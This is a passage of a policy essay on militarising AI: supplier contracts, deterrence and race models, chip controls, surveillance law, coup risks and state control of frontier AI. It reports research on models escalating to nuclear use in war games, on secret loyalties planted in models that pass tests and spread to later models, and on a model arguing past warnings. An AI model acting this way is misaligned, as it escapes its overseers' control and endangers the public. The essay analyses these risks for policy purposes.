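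In military operations, the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. A supplier that can't see how officers use its model can't check whether that use is lawful. Courts may never hear a case, because the people affected seldom learn that an AI system was involved.

Supporters of the Pentagon's terms can reply that soldiers and other suppliers work under the same limit. A company's own rules aren't obviously more reliable, since the company can drop them when they become expensive. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Unlike a contract, which binds only the company that insisted on it, a law would also bind xAI and every future supplier. If the law is too weak, supporters can argue, Congress should strengthen it.

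This reply is right about who should set the limit, but it assumes that Congress will act. The Pentagon largely sets its own limits on autonomous weapons until the Senate's draft rules, or something like them, become law. Contracts can help in the meantime. OpenAI says its agreement refers to the laws and policies in force at the time of signing, so that the Pentagon can't loosen the terms just by rewriting a directive. Congress could also amend the 2018 supply chain law so that it doesn't cover limits a supplier states openly in its contract. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy a model on those terms, but it couldn't treat the company as a saboteur for offering them.

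## Would militarising AI deter rivals or feed an arms race?

Supporters of faster adoption argue that the United States can't risk holding back, because a Chinese AI company has much less room to refuse its government than Anthropic, which could refuse the Pentagon's terms and take the US government to court. Military AI probably helps deter China where it makes a Chinese attack less likely to succeed. It is more likely to feed an arms race where it threatens a rival's nuclear forces or gives an advantage to whichever side tests its systems least. Agreed limits could slow that race, but only where each side can check the other's compliance, which isn't possible for most software.

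### The case for deterrence

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack by making an attack look too damaging to the attacker or too likely to fail. Suppose China's leaders value taking Taiwan at 100 points and count a failed invasion as a loss of 100. If they expect a 60 per cent chance of success, invading is worth 20 points to them on average. If AI-guided drones and faster intelligence cut that chance to 40 per cent, invading is worth minus 20, so they have a reason not to try.

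American restraint wouldn't have this effect, and China would have no obligation to match it. The United States couldn't easily wait and catch up later either. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, points out that armed forces need years to turn AI into a battlefield advantage. A country that starts only after its rival's weapons appear could be exposed for years.

The deterrence argument fits some kinds of AI better than others, because a capability can't deter a rival who doesn't know about it. The Pentagon can show off a thousand interceptor drones in an exercise, but if it demonstrates a way into China's military networks, Chinese engineers will close it. Hacking tools therefore have to stay secret, so they do little to prevent a war, though they may help win one. A growing lead can also be dangerous, since the side falling behind may attack while it still has a chance.

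### How far behind is China?

US intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor" in AI in their annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, and said it aims to overtake the United States as global leader by 2030. China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and incorporating swarms into its military doctrine, according to The Cipher Brief. Chinese analysts have also discussed using large groups of underwater drones to track American missile submarines, the Modern War Institute at West Point reports. The Chinese military uses DeepSeek's models for non-combat work such as modernising its healthcare, but Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a DeepSeek-powered vehicle that could carry out combat support tasks by itself.

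It is hard to know how well any of this would work. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so there is no Chinese equivalent of the evidence from Iran and Ukraine.

The gap between the two countries' AI models is easier to measure. DeepSeek acknowledged that its V4 model, released in 2026, was three to six months behind the best American systems, while the research group Epoch AI put the gap at closer to seven months. AISI's estimate for hacking ability is similar. These comparisons leave out unreleased models, which both countries have. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that the real gap could therefore be smaller or larger.

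A six-month lead means little to an army that takes several years to adopt a technology. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told the same site that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to whoever deploys them faster and connects them better to operational data and command systems. This is a good argument for military adoption, but it gives little reason to rush each new frontier model into service. The United States loses little if proper testing delays a model by a few months. China can compel its companies to cooperate, but The Cairo Review argues that heavy state control could make those companies lose their best researchers.

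### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive preparations look threatening to another, which arms in response and leaves both less safe. AI could cause one by making missile submarines easier to find. These submarines are hard to find now, so a country that has them can retaliate even after a surprise nuclear attack. If the US Navy used AI to find Chinese submarines to protect its aircraft carriers, China couldn't rule out the Navy using the same system to sink China's missile submarines at the start of a nuclear war. China might then build more warheads or prepare to launch them sooner.

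The Modern War Institute doubts that AI would give submarine hunters a lasting advantage, because it can also improve decoys and camouflage. But neither side could easily tell who was ahead, and that uncertainty alone could drive an arms race.

Work meant to make AI safer can also look threatening. The NSA, which tests American models, also looks for ways into Chinese networks. The Cairo Review warns that if Washington treats frontier AI only as something to deny China, Beijing will see every tie between the government and an AI company as evidence of containment.

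The table shows why both sides may build weapons that neither wants. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first.

| | China holds back | China builds |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **US builds** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choice between building military AI and holding back can be modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, with each outcome scored by how good it is for each country. If China holds back, the United States scores 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If China builds, the United States scores 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better in both cases, and the same is true for China, so both build and score 1 when they could have scored 3 by both holding back. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests how AI models handle such choices, presents a treaty limiting autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma.

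Suppose the two sides agree to hold back. If either builds in secret, the other has a probability p of finding out early enough to start building too. A side that cheats gets 5 if the other misses it and 1 if the other catches it, which averages 5 − 4p. Keeping the agreement gets each side 3, so cheating is better only if p is below 50 per cent. At 75 per cent, cheating averages 2. Holding back is then the best choice for each side as long as the other does the same, though it is still a mistake against a rival that is already building.

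Inspections must be more reliable when countries have more to gain from cheating. If being the only country with superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, were worth 20 instead of 5, each side would need almost a 90 per cent chance of catching a cheat. But a superintelligence that nobody can control is no use to the country that builds it. If being the only country to have one were worth just 2, neither side would gain by breaking the agreement, even without inspectors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

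### Why a race makes developers less careful

In the payoff table, building is a single choice, but states and companies also choose how carefully to build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled that choice in *Racing to the Precipice*, where several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

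Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each of the n teams settles on s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1. At that point, cutting safety slightly further would gain a team as much from winning more often as it would lose from causing more disasters. With two teams and both µ and e equal to 1, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. The paper has other formulas for teams that know their own capability or everyone's. With µ at 1, they give these risks:

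| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the 2013 model, enmity and extra competitors increase the risk, as expected, but so does knowing where the teams stand. A team that knows it is weak takes chances, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information can raise or lower the risk, since rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less. Neither result counts against inspections under a treaty. The teams in the 2013 model have no agreement to keep, so they can use information only to race.

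The model is limited because it allows only one winner, gives every team the same enmity towards every other, and assumes that safety always slows development. In practice, a more reliable system may also be more useful, particularly to an army. Nobody has measured µ or e for the United States and China, so the percentages aren't forecasts. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) used a different model and found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a state that is behind uses a risky technology only once it has caught up.

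Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. The Pentagon's January strategy put speed ahead of alignment, as a team in the model does when it fears a rival's success almost as much as a disaster.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, proposes using deterrence to restrain the race itself. In it, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

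A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Because each side knows that the other can do this, neither should try to rush to superintelligence. Under this proposal, states would explain in advance how they would escalate and would build data centres away from cities. In the payoff example, sabotage would make cheating less attractive by destroying what the cheat had built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) mentions earlier work on using the threat of sabotage to sustain cooperation between the United States and China.

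One criticism is that a state may not know when to act. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles, but the Modern War Institute sees no likely equivalent for superintelligence. Companies' internal models are often ahead of the ones they have released. A state could therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its training across many data centres, so an attack might delay it by only a few months. A bombing raid would do more damage but could start a war between nuclear powers. Fear of sabotage gives each side a reason to hide its work, which makes the first problem worse.

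Supporters of MAIM can reply that the threat doesn't have to be precise. Large training projects are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity, and employees talk. A government that can't be sure its project is secret may hold back, and a covert cyberattack is much less likely to start a war than a missile strike. These replies make it believable that states would spy on and sabotage one another, but they don't show that the result would be stable. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM it has to strike first, based on a forecast about a rival's software.

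### What language models do in simulated crises

Military AI could also cause a war if it gave leaders aggressive advice. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting language models in charge of eight simulated countries that dealt with one another for 14 days. The models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested escalated early on and tended to build up their armed forces. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training escalated the most.

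In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) presented 214 national security experts and three OpenAI models with the same crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The experts and models chose about half of the 21 possible actions at similar rates. But the models couldn't imitate different kinds of people, since telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to its choices.

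Those models are long out of date. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both players announced an intended action and then secretly chose their real one. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some kind of concession. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. When one side took a nuclear-level step, including a threat, the other backed down only a quarter of the time.

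*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested eight AI models on 151 multiple-choice scenarios. Each model answered every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. The models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

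| Study | What the models had to do | How often they chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Run eight nations for 14 days | At most 0.21% of actions with safety training, about 7% without |
| Payne | Lead one side through a nuclear crisis | At least one battlefield nuclear strike in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer a single question about a crisis | A strike in under 2% of answers, a threat in 8% to 22% |

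Payne's figure looks far worse than Jensen's partly because it counts whole games. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had a random 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of such games would include at least one. The rest of the difference probably comes from the pressure Payne built in. His scenarios threatened players with defeat, and random accidents sometimes made their moves more aggressive than they had chosen.

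Users may be able to make models less likely to escalate. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and making its answers less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature. But if a sentence or two can reduce escalation this much, an officer's choice of words could also increase it. The study also didn't measure whether the nations that escalated less achieved their goals.

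None of these experiments shows what would happen in a real crisis, where a model would advise people who have their own information and fear the consequences. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be. The best-supported finding is that the models are inconsistent, so a staff officer who asks once and gets a firm recommendation can't tell that the model might recommend something else if asked again.

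### Chip controls

The United States also tries to keep its lead by limiting China's access to the chips that train and run AI models. The policy has not been consistent. The Commerce Department cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. The Cipher Brief reported that none of the chips had arrived by mid-2026 because Beijing was steering its companies towards Chinese chips.

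Chinese developers could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

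Congress may go further. In early December it was considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A separate bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would let Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries.

Chip controls could make the race safer or more dangerous. In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams. If a chip rule widened the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and left enmity at 0.5, safety would rise from 0.6 to 0.8. If the rule also raised enmity to 0.8, safety would instead fall to 0.5. The benefit depends on how China reacts and on whether American developers spend the extra time on testing.

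### Talks with China and limits on AI companies

President Trump discussed AI with Chinese leaders in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two countries would set up a protocol on good practice, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead". That may be true, but an American lead also gives China a reason to catch up before it agrees to anything more important. The protocol is a sensible start, because neither government wants terrorists to have these models and neither has to give up a weapon.

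The country leading in AI might share some of its technology in return for restraint by its rivals. An executive at OpenAI has suggested an international body for AI, possibly including China, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Nobody enforces the pact, and each side keeps to it out of self-interest. But when the rewards for being first are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries.

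OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), developers would agree on the limits and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

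Even with a better measure, this agreement would do little to limit most military AI. It concerns how capable the strongest models become, but a drone can recognise tanks using a small model. The agreement could still slow the race for superintelligence if Chinese developers joined. If they didn't, American companies would face the same choice as the country that holds back alone in the payoff table.

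### Can arms control separate defensive AI from offensive AI?

A treaty that allowed defensive systems and banned offensive ones would ease the security dilemma, because each side could protect itself without frightening the other. It would work only if inspectors could tell the two apart, which they often can with hardware. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and inspectors could count them. With AI, the difference between defence and attack is often in the software, which an owner can change after the inspectors leave.

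| Possible limit | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Partly, by tracking chips and electricity use |
| Number and range of attack drones | Partly, by inspecting factories and bases |
| Drones that attack without human approval | Hardly, since a software update can remove the approval step |
| AI models for breaking into networks | Hardly, since the same models find flaws to repair |
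| Human control of nuclear launch | Hardly, but states have little to gain by cheating |

The distinction between AI-enabled and AI-weaponised defence is therefore more useful for setting a country's own rules than for writing a treaty. The US government can order its forces not to let a drone hunt people and can check that they obey, but China can't see whether they do. A treaty would do better to limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and long-range drones, whether or not their owners call them defensive.

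A promise that nobody can verify may still be worth making if breaking it would endanger the country that broke it. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea, which said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Russia is one of the seven, but it reportedly still maintains Perimeter, a semi-automated Soviet system for retaliating if a nuclear strike cuts off the country's leaders.

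## What would militarisation do to civil liberties and the balance of power at home?

Governments have always needed a great many people to watch or suppress a population. The chance that some of them will refuse is a check on government, much as human control of nuclear launch preserves the chance that somebody will refuse. AI has already removed much of the labour that limited surveillance, and American law hasn't adapted. The danger that a small group could use AI to seize power is more distant, since it depends on machines that can replace soldiers and officials. But companies could also gain that power if the state stays out of AI.

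### How AI removes the labour limit on surveillance

During the Vietnam War, the US Army spied on civil rights groups, anti-war protesters and women's liberation groups at home. It ran about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. Watching ten times as many people just as closely would have required roughly ten times as many agents, any of whom might have objected. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence captain, exposed the programme in 1970, and Congress held hearings.

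Suppose an agency holds the messages of a million people who each send 40 a day. If an analyst needs ten seconds per message, reading one day's messages takes about 111,000 hours, or a day's work for 13,900 analysts. At $50 an hour, that costs about $5.6 million a day. An AI model might use 50 tokens (word fragments) to read each message and write a note on it, or 2 billion tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the model costs $2,000 a day. Even at ten times that price, the analysts would cost nearly 280 times as much.

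Language models can also answer questions that older software couldn't. Earlier tools mostly linked records that shared a name or phone number. A model can identify the author of an anonymous post from its style and content, or infer someone's politics from messages that never mention a party. An analyst could ask it which people in a set of messages are likely to join a protest.

Cheap searches still make mistakes. Suppose 100 of the million people are dangerous, and the model catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. More than 99 per cent of the people on its list would then be innocent. Checking everyone on the list properly would bring back some of the labour cost. Just Security warns that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a flag more than for acting on a false one, and that the person flagged may end up on a watchlist that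 is nearly impossible to challenge.

### What surveillance the law allows

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had carried out a search when they obtained a man's phone location history from Google (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026). Police therefore generally need a warrant for such data (Bomboy, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*, 2026). But *Chatrie* and the 2018 case it built on were both about data that the government had forced a company to hand over. Neither case settled whether agencies may buy such data instead, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* (2026).

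Federal agencies buy personal data. Just Security recounts reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data taken from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The FBI's director confirmed this year that the bureau buys Americans' location data, according to a speech in the Congressional Record (2026). In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate didn't take it up.

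Legal scholars disagree about whether the Fourth Amendment applies to these purchases. Tokson (2024), in *Government Purchases of Private Data*, challenges the assumption that it never can. *End-Running Warrants* argues that it doesn't, because buying data on the open market isn't "state action" in the constitutional sense, even though people reasonably expect their location records to stay private. Tokson's position fits better with *Chatrie*, which depended on how much the records reveal. Still, agencies can keep buying until a court or Congress stops them.

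Purchases are one of three main ways that Americans' data reaches security agencies without individual warrants:

| Route | What agencies obtain | What a court does |
|---|---|---|
| Data brokers | Location, browsing and other commercial records | Nothing before the purchase |
| Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | Communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans | Approves yearly rules, but not each target |
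| Executive Order 12333 | Foreign intelligence, including data collected abroad in bulk | Nothing |

Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but orders already in force continue until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). They will probably expire on 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Section 702 programme had 349,823 targets in 2025. Executive Order 12333 allows broader surveillance. Under one programme, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*.

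The case for Section 702 is substantial. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that losing it would increase the risk to US forces (Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026)). The FBI also searched the data for information about Americans 7,413 times in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

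NSPM-11 bans "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", but agencies can still use all three routes if they follow the existing rules. One Georgetown analyst thought it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's models for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law (*Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026)). He may be right about the Pentagon's intentions, but those restrictions don't clearly cover data that agencies buy. OpenAI's amended contract rules out deliberate monitoring of Americans through "commercially acquired" personal information (cybertechmag (2026)), but it doesn't rule out unintentional monitoring or cover other companies' models.

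### How AI gets around privacy rules

Agencies have rules to protect Americans whose messages they collect while spying on foreigners. Just Security describes how language models could weaken the main ones:

- Agencies normally delete unreviewed data after five years, unless an official finds an intelligence reason to keep it. A model can draft such reasons by the thousand, leaving the official to sign them.
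- Reports replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and an analyst must ask to see the name. A model may work out who it is from the context, without a request that anyone can audit.
- Under Section 702, extra rules apply when an analyst searches for a particular American. A model asked who is organising a protest can return that person's messages although nobody typed the name.

The last problem could undermine the reform that civil liberties groups want most. One Senate bill would require a warrant to search Section 702 data using terms that identify an American. A search by meaning might not use such a term, so the requirement might not apply. Congress could avoid this by requiring a warrant before any person or AI system opens or summarises an American's messages, however the messages were found.

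Congress may not have time to settle such details. In November, members of both parties wanted to restore Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress sat. Baratta (2026) objected in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme.

### When soldiers can refuse

A leader who orders a crackdown needs other people to carry it out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power, and the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days. But refusal doesn't always stop a crackdown. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and other officers obeyed.

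Suppose an illegal operation needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing or warning the public. The chance that all of them go along with it is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only ten people, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, and one refusal seldom stops an army, so the true difference may be smaller, but ten loyal people would still be much easier to find than a thousand.

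Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways a small group could exploit this:

1. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey him or her, even when an order is illegal.
2. Someone with access to a model's training could give it a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests, and if it helped to build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
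3. A few people in a company or government could keep much stronger AI to themselves, and use it to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons.

They propose that developers and governments bar AI systems from helping with coups, and that outside experts check models for secret loyalties. Companies would protect their models against tampering, including by their own senior staff. Several institutions would have access to the strongest systems, and no single person would control a large share of the military's AI.

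This argument is about what future systems would make possible, and no country has yet had such a coup. US forces still rely on people to approve targets, maintain aircraft and guard buildings. The plotters would also take a great risk. A participant in the online discussion of the coups report argued that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power when they couldn't easily use people to control the AI, and that this would help a misaligned system take power for itself.

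### Would the existing checks hold?

American law still binds the people who give orders to machines. Service members must refuse clearly illegal orders, and the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally bars using federal troops as police. President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and marines to six cities in 2025 to police protests. That December, the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while a lawsuit continued.

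Courts could act because everyone could see the troops. But someone whose messages an AI system has searched will rarely find out, and so can rarely sue. Congress can act in advance more easily than the courts, because it funds the Pentagon's purchases of these systems. It has also ended surveillance programmes before, including the NSA's bulk collection of phone records.

Rival agencies can obstruct a plot too, if they don't all depend on the same systems. NSPM-11 directs agencies to buy from several suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model wouldn't reach every agency. But it also orders defence and intelligence agencies to set up shared exchanges of data and models, which would reduce duplicated work but could spread one compromised model across many agencies.

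These checks make a sudden AI-enabled coup unlikely with today's systems. They are weaker against gradual change, in which each new system replaces a few more people for sound practical reasons and nobody notices how few people remain who could refuse an order.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

Developers could try to build the missing check into the machines. If a company trains a model not to fire on peaceful protesters, every copy should refuse, without the fatigue or grief that can affect a soldier's judgment. A reliable system might even obey the laws of war better than frightened or vengeful soldiers do.

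But it's hard for a model to know whether an order is legal. An officer could describe a crowd of protesters as armed attackers, and an enemy could disguise soldiers as civilians to make the model hold its fire. In AISI's replays, Mythos 5 tended to argue its way past warnings, which suggests that a model might also reason its way out of following a legal rule. A trick that fools one copy of a model will probably work on all of them.

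This safeguard also conflicts with the demand for full government control. NSPM-11 requires AI to be steerable, which it defines as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" towards given objectives. A government that can do this freely can also train the AI not to refuse. If the company controls when the AI refuses, unelected executives decide which orders the military can carry out.

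The memorandum leaves room for a compromise, since it also requires AI to operate within the law. Congress could write a short public list of orders that military AI must never carry out, such as attacking members of Congress or blocking an election. If given such an order, the system would stop and alert several designated officials, but do nothing else. Neither the Pentagon nor the supplier could change the list alone, and outside inspectors would test whether the refusals worked. This wouldn't prevent every abuse, but a plotter would have to persuade more people, and the list would rarely affect a commander in an ordinary battle.

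### What secrecy costs

Agencies have good reason to hide whom they are watching and how, because a target who knows a phone is monitored will stop using it, but secrecy about their mistakes is harder to defend. On 17 March 2026, the secret court that oversees the Section 702 surveillance programme found major compliance problems, according to a speech in the Congressional Record. In April, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the court's order within 15 days. The government still had not published it in early December, while Congress was deciding whether to renew the programme.

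Outside researchers can't easily study AI on classified networks either. They don't know how often a model wrongly links an American to a foreign spy, or whether it makes more mistakes in Arabic than in English. An agency won't discover every error by using the model. If the model flags someone as a threat and that person never attacks anybody, the agency can't tell whether the model was wrong or something else prevented the attack.

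Classified oversight can catch some of these problems, as the court's March ruling shows. But Congress restricted the bulk collection of phone records only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of it in 2013. Agencies could publish error rates and the rules their AI must follow without revealing any targets.

### NSPM-11's own protections

Four days after Trump signed NSPM-11, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, published *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It argues that the memorandum tells agencies to respect rights but gives them little guidance on how to do so. The Biden framework had listed forbidden uses, identified others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. EPIC also objects that the new text refers to the privacy of "American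 citizens", although many noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional rights.

The administration calls civil liberties "non-negotiable" in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The memorandum bans censorship and unlawful surveillance, and requires every use of AI to be consistent with the Constitution. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, are more favourable to the memorandum than EPIC is. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change in the memorandum, but he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, wants Congress to put the surveillance ban into law.

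EPIC's complaint about missing detail is the stronger one. A memorandum can't take away noncitizens' constitutional rights, but officials need to know which uses require extra checks, and NSPM-11 left that to a governance policy due in September. It also includes the standard clause that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a person harmed by a breach would have to rely on some other law.

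### If power gathers in companies instead

Keeping the military out of AI wouldn't spread power evenly. A few companies would still run the strongest models, and the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrain them. Anthropic's search of its transcripts for misbehaving models was a sensible safety measure, but a company could use the same method to look for critics or commercial secrets. Davidson and his co-authors warn about AI systems with secret loyalties and about exclusive access to AI, and these warnings apply to chief executives as much as to presidents.

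Companies have less power to abuse than a state does. They can't arrest anyone, and their customers can often change suppliers. The state already has police, prisons and an army, so giving it exclusive control of the strongest AI would be more dangerous to liberty than leaving that AI with several competing companies. That difference shrinks if one company pulls far ahead of the others or supplies the models that run most of the government's systems.

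The state and the companies do not always restrain each other. For example, companies collect records that the government might need a warrant to demand, and brokers sell those records to the government. A privacy law that limited what companies may collect and sell would reduce the power of both the companies and the state.

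## Should the government take control of frontier AI development?

The government can control what AI companies release without owning them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market with a single letter. Full public ownership would give the government much more power, but it would need a new law and could drive away the people who build the models. Legal authority to block dangerous releases is easier to defend than ownership, as long as Congress sets the rules and they apply to every developer.

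### Six instruments

The main options, from roughly the least control to the most, are:

| Instrument | Existing law | Main cost | What would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | None that requires it | Expert staff and some delay | Developers could no longer decline |
| Licensing | Export controls, which cover only foreign access | Slower releases, especially for small firms | Officials could block a release |
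| Defense Production Act order | A 1950 law that Congress must keep renewing | Lawsuits and lost cooperation | The government could get priority, and perhaps dictate terms |
| Equity stake | Companies can agree to sell or give shares | The price, and a conflict of interest | The public would share the profits |
| Government-led consortium | Antitrust protection for approved agreements | Less competition | Rivals would pool researchers or chips |
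| Full ownership | None | Compensation, and probably staff | Officials would direct the research |

Mandatory testing would close the biggest gap in the voluntary framework, but companies would still decide whether to release a model. Licensing would give that decision to officials. Closed models lead open ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, and a 30-day licence review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. That is a real drawback, but a developer could keep working on its next model during the review.

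In a consortium, the companies would stay private but work together on research or safety. Rivals that coordinate usually risk an antitrust case, but the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence if they act under an approved voluntary agreement. That provision is one of the few in the act that don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

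Full ownership has the weakest legal basis. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. A year later, Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review interprets this as an early sign of contingency planning, not an immediate policy. That seems right, because a workable takeover law would have to specify what the government could take, when, and at what price.

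### What the Defense Production Act can compel

When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act in February, it wasn't clear what he would order the company to do. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the answer depends on the demand:

1. The government could demand the same product as other customers, but ahead of them. This power is well established, and agencies use it regularly.
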